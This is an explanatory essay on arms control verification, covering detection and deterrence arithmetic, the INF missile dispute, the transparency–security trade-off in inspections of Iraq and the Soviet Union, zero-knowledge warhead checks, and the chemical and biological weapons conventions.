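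Even a standard that makes military sense may be hard to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its supporters would have called verification adequate if it could detect secret production greater than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That allowed 1 per cent a year, which was 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium. SIPRI calculates that 1 per cent of the stockpile could supply at least 1,000 weapons. By the IAEA's figures, which are for a first bomb rather than a superpower's more efficient designs, the two amounts together would make fewer than 400. Brown thought that a president who accepted such a margin would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

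Nelson argues that negotiators seldom know the probabilities they would need to replace these arguments with a calculation of risk. The invented example assumed ten secret tests among 100 tremors, but nobody in Washington could have known the real number in 1963.

### What follows detection

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé complained in *Foreign Affairs* that the arms control debate focused too much on catching violations. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts his argument that even certain discovery will not deter a government from cheating if it believes it can discourage, dodge or absorb the reaction.

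In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may change its policy towards the violator, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that. He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He also doubted that governments would keep up economic and political sanctions, since an injured country often has other plans that it does not want to endanger over a past violation.

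He thought restoring the balance would deter little, because the violator could reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose cheating brings a gain of G if nobody notices, and the chance of detection is p. If the other side only restores the balance, a cheat who gets caught ends up where it started, so its expected gain is (1 − p)G. That is positive unless detection is certain. If the other side also imposes a cost of C, cheating stops paying when:

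C > G(1 − p)/p

With a detection chance of 90 per cent, the punishment needs to be only a ninth as large as the gain from cheating. At 50 per cent it has to equal the gain, and at 20 per cent it has to be four times as large. A state can therefore make up for poor monitoring with a harsher response, provided the violator believes the threat. The violator might doubt it because, as Iklé saw, a country that punishes a violation has to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous arms race, which he called a "double sacrifice".

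Forty years later, according to Roberts, many treaties had their own commissions for disputes, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort for some of them. But agreements with many members brought a new problem, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breaches of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. The Iranian case has followed a similar course. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Two months later Russia and China, which can both veto action there, joined Iran in a statement that tied the return of inspectors to an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks.

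### The Russian missile

The INF Treaty shows how much time can pass between detection and response. Its ban on land-based missiles started at a range of 500 kilometres, regardless of warhead. Inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of their existing banned missiles. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence. American officials learned after 2010 that a Russian missile raised a compliance problem (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020).

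The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in several meetings from 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). It made the accusation public in July 2014. In October 2016 it called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. Russia denied the accusation, and the talks made little progress. By February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, which it calls the 9M729.

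According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States also considered new missiles, partly to give Russia a reason to settle. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would begin research on a land-based missile with a range the treaty banned, and it restricted trade with Russian companies involved in the 9M729. The treaty allowed this research as long as there were no flight tests. Neither step changed Russian policy. Trump said in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, gave formal notice in February 2019, and withdrew that August. Later that month, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

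Russian officials insisted throughout that the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of violations. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts, who would estimate its range from features such as the size of its fuel tanks, under procedures that protected its other secrets. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch container to foreign officers and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away and said a display could not establish how far the missile flew.

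By Nitze's test, detection seems to have come early enough, since the United States complained to Russia nearly four years before the reports of deployment. But the United States then failed to deny Russia the benefit of the violation, or at least responded so slowly that Russia had the missile in service while the United States was still starting its research. The American response in 2019 was what Iklé called restorative, and it left Russia with a head start.

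On a milder reading, the violation was not very significant. Russia could already put cruise missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft without breaking the treaty, so Washington may have seen little reason for a drastic response. That would explain the delayed response, but not why the treaty ended over the issue. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in the American journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, partly blames the treaty's rigidity. The treaty imposed the same ban everywhere and permanently, and Russia increasingly resented it as circumstances changed. The article recommends that future agreements include more flexible ways to review terms and settle disputes.

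### False alarms and secret sources

The American response may have been slow partly because an accusation is hard to withdraw. Every detection method sometimes produces false alarms, and when cheating is rare, most alarms may be false even if the method is good.

When the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing from a plant's accounts, it usually accepts a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. Where it wants a high chance of detection, it aims for 90 per cent. If it tested 1,000 accounts with nothing missing and ten with material missing, it would get 50 false alarms and nine true ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real. If it set a stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 1 per cent but detection to 70 per cent, it would get ten false alarms and seven true ones. About 41 per cent of its alarms would then be real, but it would miss three of the ten cases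 instead of one. An alarm is therefore usually a reason to look again. A state that has inspectors can send them, but the United States could not do so under the INF Treaty after 2001.

Further observation from a distance may not resolve a suspicion. In November 2026, an American institute used satellite images to identify a fortified underground site that Iran was building unusually fast, midway between two of its nuclear sites. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) reports that the institute could not say what the site was for or rule out a nuclear purpose.

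A government that makes a wrong or unsupported accusation is less likely to be believed later. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins as weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, where witnesses had reported "yellow rain". Some scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Roberts thinks the affair persuaded many of America's friends that they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

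Publishing evidence of a violation can show the violator how its rival detected it. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that the official American report on the 9M729 described the kinds of information that the United States had given Russia but did not disclose the details. If the report had given the date and distance of a test flight, Russian engineers might have worked out which sensors had tracked it and hidden the next one. SIPRI adds that some uncertainty about what the other side can see may discourage cheating. By contrast, Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that American monitoring was better than Soviet leaders realised and that they would worry more about cheating if they knew.

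Secrecy also leaves the public and allied governments dependent on experts. When President Kennedy first saw photographs of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, the pictures meant little to an untrained eye, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that the analysts' conviction persuaded him. An ally with less confidence in those analysts may want more evidence.

On 30 November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how the United States thought Russia had disguised its missile. Russia had first flown it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test could look legal until an analyst recognised that both involved the same missile. Four days later the NATO foreign ministers declared Russia in violation. They had probably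 seen much of the evidence in private, but by then more than four years had passed since the first public accusation. Russia had also learned that American intelligence could connect the two sets of tests.

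## When inspection endangers the state that is inspected

The United States lost some secrecy about its sensors when Dan Coats published the evidence. A state that admits foreign inspectors can lose much more. Inspectors who search a military base for forbidden weapons also see how many permitted weapons it holds, where the guards stand and which buildings matter most, and their government could use all of this in a war. The inspected state cannot know whether that government will, so it can be left guessing about the monitor's intentions, even though verification spares the monitor from having to guess about its own rival.

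Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the *transparency–security trade-off*. Their condition for a deal without inspectors requires only that states do not gain by cheating. Proposition 3 of their article, which covers deals with inspectors, also requires that the monitor do no better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

### A floor and a ceiling

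More intrusive inspections raise the monitor's chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat. If that chance is below a certain level, the floor, the inspected state gains by cheating. If it is above another level, the ceiling, inspectors learn so much that the monitor would rather attack its rival, or outbuild it, than keep the deal. When the floor is below the ceiling, any chance of detection between them will support a deal. When the floor is above the ceiling, no deal is possible, because any inspections strict enough to deter cheating are too revealing to accept.

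The invented values from the earlier example can be used to find the ceiling. The whole prize was worth 10, and without a deal the monitor got 5.6 and the arming state 3.4. Suppose the arming state expels the inspectors and openly starts to build. It pays 0.1 for a one-in-five chance of a future worth 7, and otherwise falls back to 3.4. Counted from the next period, this is worth:

0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ 4.0

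A deal has to offer the arming state at least that much, so it can offer the monitor at most 6.0. The monitor will break the deal if inspections would let it get more than 6.0 from a conflict.

In the table below, the monitor's own intelligence detects 30 per cent of failed attempts, which is too few, so the monitor needs inspectors. The rows differ in how much military advantage the inspected state is assumed to lose to the monitor for every ten percentage points of added detection.

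| Advantage lost per ten points | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | None | A deal is possible |
| 0.1 | 58% | 69% | A deal is possible |
| 0.2 | 72% | 50% | No deal |

An inspecting state with a tempting alternative to the agreement demands a larger share of the benefits to stay in it. That leaves less to reward the inspected state for complying, which raises the minimum amount of inspection needed to deter cheating.

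Outside the model, the inspected state can only estimate how tempted the monitor will be, and a cautious government will put the ceiling low.

The first row of the table is an example of the earlier result that a deal is always possible if inspections give the monitor no military advantage. This holds even if a state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would know at once that the work had begun, and would respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Signing would leave it no worse off, and both states would save the cost of arming while the deal lasted.

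As before, the result assumes short periods and no false alarms. It also assumes that inspectors could, in principle, detect everything at trivial cost. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because the monitor may punish a state that complies.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out even though everyone already knows it is arming. It refuses inspection because openness would weaken it in a war.

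### What else inspectors would see

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets lie near the weapon. The Soviet Union rejected inspections of its own territory for decades, but in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its other forces.

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on making them into bombs. The plants that produce these materials are large, few and slow, and inspectors can watch them without entering many military bases. Bomb-making needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to bases all over the country. The 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Iran could reasonably fear that inspectors at those bases would help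 the United States choose targets.

Weapons that resemble civilian goods require more intrusive inspection. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from such inspection than one whose army runs the factories and whose government conceals the state of the economy.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of economic sanctions to its disarmament. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes.

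According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Even so, it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States led an invasion in March 2003, and its search teams found no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman blame the trade-off for Iraq's obstruction. Throughout these years the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, partly by helping his domestic opponents. To confirm that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to search the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also had to question the security office that had both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security. The CIA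 penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might also fear for its safety. Suppose an Iraq with weapons would block a palace search 95 per cent of the time and a disarmed Iraq 90 per cent. A refusal should then raise an observer's estimate that Iraq has weapons only from 50 to 51 per cent. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure Washington either, because Iraq had previously hidden its programmes well and American intelligence agencies in 2002 did not expect to find much. They based their conclusion that Iraq had weapons almost entirely on presumption.

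The trade-off explains Iraq's conduct in the late 1990s better than its conduct before 1995. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, argues that Saddam and his advisers gave up cooperating as they came to believe that sanctions would never end. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had surrendered everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. At first Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, fearing that new admissions would bring more punishment. It disclosed much more in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected and could reveal the information anyway. According to the chapter, fear for the regime's survival did matter later, especially after 1998, by which time the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone.

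In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) adds that Iraq's leaders were unlikely to get sanctions lifted whether they revealed more or kept denying, and that they could not fully control the officials who had to carry out their orders. Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Coe and Vaynman report that no evidence supports an older explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and the book chapter finds no new evidence for it.

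These explanations suggest different remedies. Inspectors who kept what they learned in the palaces secret might have reassured a leader who feared a coup, but they could not have convinced him that the United States would ever let sanctions end.

Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided war without the trade-off. Whether they are right depends on why the United States invaded, which historians still dispute. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides these historians into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the security school is right, complete inspections would have removed much of the reason for war. If the hegemony school is right, the United States might have invaded even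 if it knew Iraq was disarmed, and Saddam had good reason not to let anyone inspect his palaces.

### Battleships but not aircraft

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that none were needed. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on the work. The British Admiralty admitted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but thought that large ones would not. The *Bismarck* exceeded the limit by 6,700 tons, which suggests that the Admiralty was too confident.

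The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so spies alone could not tell who was complying. Inspectors could have judged compliance better than spies, and British and French officials both thought the Allied inspections of German forces and aviation after 1919 had worked.

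Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty, and ministers worried that inspectors might reveal to the French how little that guarantee was worth. The United States did not want Japanese inspectors to see its defences in the Philippines.

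Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided the problem by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since spies could have checked such a ban without inspectors. But no government would have given up lorries to get rid of tanks.

A rival explanation is that states tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this explanation in British and American records. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

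The search for advantage is a stronger rival explanation. Maurer argued that American officials often supported limits that favoured the United States. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. Their reply explains why such a state might sign an agreement, but a weaker state may still refuse a limit it could easily verify because the limit would keep it weaker.

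Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections that its own officials privately considered unacceptable at home. Those talks failed, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made inspections unnecessary. They also note that the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missiles, so either the satellites or the smaller gap in weapons could explain why SALT I succeeded.

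### From "anytime, anywhere" to one factory gate

Satellites could not do the same for intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would use the visits to study its weapons.

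American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and advanced radar. People in the government called it the "Fruit Loops" plan because it would have allowed the Soviet Union to inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections.

In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for much less. They wanted above all to know whether the Soviet Union was still building the SS-20, which the treaty would ban. The factory that made it also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow, and the two looked much alike in their canisters. Their second stages had different dimensions, so American experts devised an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could use it to learn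 whether a missile was an SS-20, but very little else. The final treaty provided for permanent monitoring at one factory in each country, along with short-notice visits to other sites. American officials accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

The Soviet government changed its mind during the same period. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The civilian leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the army was mostly trying to hide its own incompetence, and that revealing it would be embarrassing but would not alter the military balance. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the missile factories, although the Americans wanted only to have inspectors at the gate. Some of these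 offers were probably bluffs.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that both sides had come to see the trade-off as mild. On the Soviet side, this shift is hard to separate from domestic politics, because the people judging how sensitive the secrets were had changed more than the secrets had. If researchers treat every accepted inspection as proof that the trade-off was mild, no case can count against the theory. The scanner is better evidence, because it reduced what inspectors could learn regardless of who was in power.

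Coe and Vaynman also disagree with scholars who blame American domestic politics for failed agreements. They think the politics were difficult mainly because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, they argue, a government could adopt monitoring strict enough to satisfy its own hawks. That would persuade hawks who worry about undetected cheating, but not Dodge, who doubts that democracies would act on a violation even if inspectors proved it.

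### Separating the answer from the secret

Neutral inspectors could remove the trade-off if they learned everything and reported only whether a state complied. But both sides would have to trust them, and an inspected state has good reason not to after the CIA penetrated UNSCOM. Negotiators have therefore also looked for ways to limit what any inspector can learn.

The simplest approach is *managed access*, in which the host controls where inspectors go and what they can see. The covers over reentry vehicles under New START are an example. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, put papers away and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of searching them all. The United States had wanted broader access in 1984, when the Defense Department supported "unimpeded" access to every military or government-owned facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs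 of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then enter unrelated American military sites just by filing a complaint.

Managed access works less well when the secret is inside the object inspectors must check. A detailed radiation reading can confirm that an object contains plutonium, but it may also reveal how the warhead is built. An *information barrier* is a sealed device that takes the reading, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device does not store or transmit the reading, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green. One safeguard is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. British and Norwegian scientists jointly developed such a device and rehearsed a warhead inspection in Norway in 2009, using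 radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

A *zero-knowledge* check goes further by never producing a reading that would reveal the design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed one for warheads. In a simplified version with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The inspectors choose a missile in service and take a warhead from it as a reference. The host is unlikely to keep dummies on its working missiles.
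2. The host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. It secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring the total to 1,000 once a real warhead has added its own.
3. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set to use for the reference and which for the object that the host says is a warhead of the same type.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into the detectors behind it.
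5. The inspectors read only the totals.

| Detector position | Loaded in advance | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Centre | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,050 |

A real warhead gives about 1,000 everywhere, whatever its design, so the inspectors learn only that it matches the reference. Neutron counts vary at random, by about 32 either way when the average is 1,000. The dummy's 1,050 could be chance, but its 1,200 and 800 could not. The host has to make the advance counts vary at random too. If it loaded exactly 700, the left-hand total would vary by only about 17, the variation in the warhead's 300 counts, and inspectors could calculate the secret number from that.

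The host could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the dummy. This would work only if the coin toss assigned that set to the dummy. Otherwise, both readings would be wrong. If the inspectors run the test five times with fresh detectors, the host's chance of cheating undetected is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

Glaser, Goldston and others tested the idea at a Princeton laboratory in 2016 with blocks of steel and aluminium. The detectors revealed when someone had rearranged the blocks, and showed no pattern when the arrangements matched. In 2018 researchers at MIT used a different method, based on gamma rays, to tell objects containing uranium from imitations with lead instead. Neither test used a real warhead. Even a perfect version would confirm only that the objects a state presents are genuine, and could not find warheads the state keeps elsewhere. Checking how a rival uses its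 AI chips without seeing its software is a similar problem in some ways.

### Better sensors and better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that whether better sensors make arms control easier depends on whether the inspected state has to cooperate in their use. A sensor that works from outside a country lets states verify more limits without adding to the danger, because they would use it to spy in any case. A sensor that needs the host's permission may have the opposite effect, because it may also make the visit more useful to a spy. On the earlier line, such a sensor moves the states to the right but may also lower the ceiling.

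The most important property of sensors of the second kind is *demonstrable control*, meaning that the monitor can limit what it collects and prove to the host that it has done so. A human inspector provides little of this. The host can decide where she goes and confiscate her notes, but it cannot stop her from turning her head or find out what she remembers. A mounted camera, by contrast, can point in one direction at a fixed resolution. An old camera may be better than a new one because both sides know what it can do.

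By this standard, small satellites help arms control. They can photograph a state's territory without its permission, and private companies sell many of the pictures, so a government that accuses a rival can publish evidence without exposing its own spy satellites. But a state that can buy the same pictures can also work out what they miss.

Drones can follow mobile missiles closely, but they are a harder case because the host cannot easily tell whether they have strayed from the agreed route or recorded more than they should. The monitoring state could prove that they have not by revealing how they work, but it may want to keep that secret.

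Vaynman is most pessimistic about AI. It can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, which helps a state that monitors from outside. But when inspectors are inside a country, AI makes it harder for the host to judge what is safe to show. Hosts used to know roughly which details to hide, but they cannot be sure that any detail is harmless if software can combine it with thousands of others. She wrote this in 2021, and the much more capable systems of 2026 have probably given hosts more reason to worry. AI may also help a cheating state fake images or disguise a tank so that software mistakes it for a delivery lorry, and the monitor would then want closer inspections to compensate.

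3D printing could make arms control agreements harder to verify in some ways and easier in others. A state could use it to make forbidden parts quickly in small workshops that are hard to find. But a printer works from digital files and can record what it makes, so a state could show inspectors those records instead of letting them walk through the factory. The records might still reveal which of its weapons often need spare parts.

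Vaynman suggests that rivals develop new inspection tools together, so that each side knows from the start what a tool can and cannot record. The INF scanner partly fits this model. American experts designed it, but they had to explain how it worked to their Soviet counterparts before the Soviet Union would accept it at the factory gate. Even so, the Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images covered a few centimetres more of each missile than the two governments had agreed.

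## Bans that depend on purpose

The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked because a banned missile and a permitted one had different dimensions. No similar device could show whether a flask of anthrax bacteria was banned. A laboratory that tests vaccines and one that makes weapons may keep the same strain in the same kind of freezer, and differ only in what their governments intend to do with it.

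Intention can affect both a party's willingness to comply with an arms control agreement and the definition of what the agreement forbids. The argument about unknowable intentions concerned willingness to comply. Under a limit of 700 deployed missiles, only that willingness matters, because a 701st missile breaks the limit whatever its purpose. Under the biological and chemical weapons conventions, both matter, because whether a substance is forbidden depends on why a state holds it.

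Compliance is harder to establish when a ban depends on purpose. If a treaty allowed two neighbours 100 missiles each, an inspector with full access could tell whether each state was complying without knowing its plans. Under a purpose-based ban, the same inspector might examine everything in two laboratories and still not know which one was breaking the rule, because that would depend on what each state planned to do with the work.

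### What the two conventions forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from making or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes.

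The drafters had good reasons to write the bans this way. A fixed list of poisons would go out of date as chemists invented new ones. Many of the substances are also *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Whether tear gas is legal depends on the purpose it is used for. The chemical convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

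The words about types and quantities make the rule easier to apply. A government with 50 grams of a toxin can say that it is testing antidotes. Testing would not explain five tonnes, so nobody would need to find out what a government with that much was planning. The rule is harder to apply when the amount could be meant for either peaceful use or weapons.

### How the chemical convention counts purposes

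The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Its inspectors use three lists, called schedules, that sort chemicals roughly by how much peaceful use they have.

| Schedule | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
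| 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | For most of the list, plants handling over one tonne a year need a declaration; inspections start at ten tonnes |
| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year need a declaration; inspections start at 200 tonnes |

An inspector at an ink factory compares the factory's records with its declaration, looks for equipment that ink production does not require, and may take samples to test for scheduled chemicals that the factory has not declared. She doesn't need to ask about the government's plans to do any of this. Her software can be set to report only the chemicals on an agreed list, which protects the company's trade secrets much as an information barrier protects a warhead design.

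Ten plants that each make 29 tonnes of phosgene a year produce 290 tonnes in total, but each plant is below the threshold for needing its own declaration. Their output might still appear in the national production and trade figures that governments must also declare.

New poisons are a bigger gap. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The purpose clause already banned using such an agent as a weapon, but the agent was not on any schedule, so routine declarations and inspections did not cover it. The member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

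Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because waterworks and factories use it in bulk. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018. The purpose of that chlorine became clear only when someone used it as a weapon.

The gap for small quantities is less serious under the test of military significance. A few grams of nerve agent can kill a defector, but an army would need tonnes, and the thresholds are set to catch production on that scale. Any member state can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, declared or not, though no state did so in the convention's first 25 years.

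### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The biological convention has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and American officials accepted a ban they could not verify partly because they thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. States are supposed to send annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody checks the declarations of those that do. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

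Quantity is also a much poorer guide to purpose for biological weapons than for chemical ones. To make tonnes of nerve agent, a state needs comparable amounts of ingredients, which leave a trail of orders and shipments. Bacteria, however, multiply from a small sample. If a culture doubles every 30 minutes and has enough food and space, one gram becomes about a tonne after 20 doublings, or ten hours. Real production takes longer and needs large tanks, but a state could keep a small, legal seed stock for years and grow enough for a weapon only when it wanted to.

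From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that would have added declarations, visits and an organisation to run them. Much was still in dispute after two years. In a working paper of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which conducted the talks, square brackets mark text that was not yet agreed, including the deadline for a state's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it and even the word "verification".

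In July 2001, the United States rejected a nearly finished verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the measures would not catch cheats but would still expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets. On this view, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, detecting cheating required more transparency than the United States could safely accept. Supporters of the protocol replied that a cheat would at least have to lie consistently to inspectors, as a state with a hidden missile does.

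That September, American newspapers revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada, which inspectors might have asked about. The Pentagon had used ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could build such a plant without attracting attention. The plant grew only harmless bacteria, and the government considered the work defensive, but American officials would probably have been alarmed to find the same plant in Iraq.

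### Five working days

States returned seriously to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers compliance and verification, including possible legally binding measures, but it can adopt a report only by consensus. It failed to adopt one in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series of reports by an independent observer of the talks.

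By the end of the August 2026 session, states had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no state has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole document fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states also remained deeply divided over export controls on biological materials and technology, which some see as protection against weapons and others as a barrier to peaceful science.

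As of early December 2026, the last session was due on 7–11 December. Even if it succeeded completely, it would not produce inspectors. States would send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, including a proposal for another working group to discuss verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, also proposed more voluntary openness but acknowledged that this is no substitute for verification.

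CBW Events defends the convention's record, pointing out that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared. The convention may deserve some of the credit. But many governments may not have wanted these weapons anyway, and one government built an enormous programme after signing.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and within about two years had created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of medicines. Biopreparat did make vaccines and other medical products, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, alongside older laboratories run by the army. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan and later became the organisation's deputy head, said the plant could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation. With that much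 capacity in reserve, the Soviet Union did not need a large stockpile in peacetime.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The following year the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but some American scientists found the official explanation credible. The question remained open until 1992, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

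Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the organisation did. American and British leaders raised this with Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

The inspectors found chambers for testing airborne germs and far more production capacity than the declared work seemed to need. Their hosts said it was all for vaccines and defence. The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective research, and some of that research, such as testing masks against anthrax, requires airborne germs. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee told a British inspector that the staff worked with smallpox. Vector was not one of the two laboratories in the world permitted to keep that virus. The employee's superiors denied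 his account.

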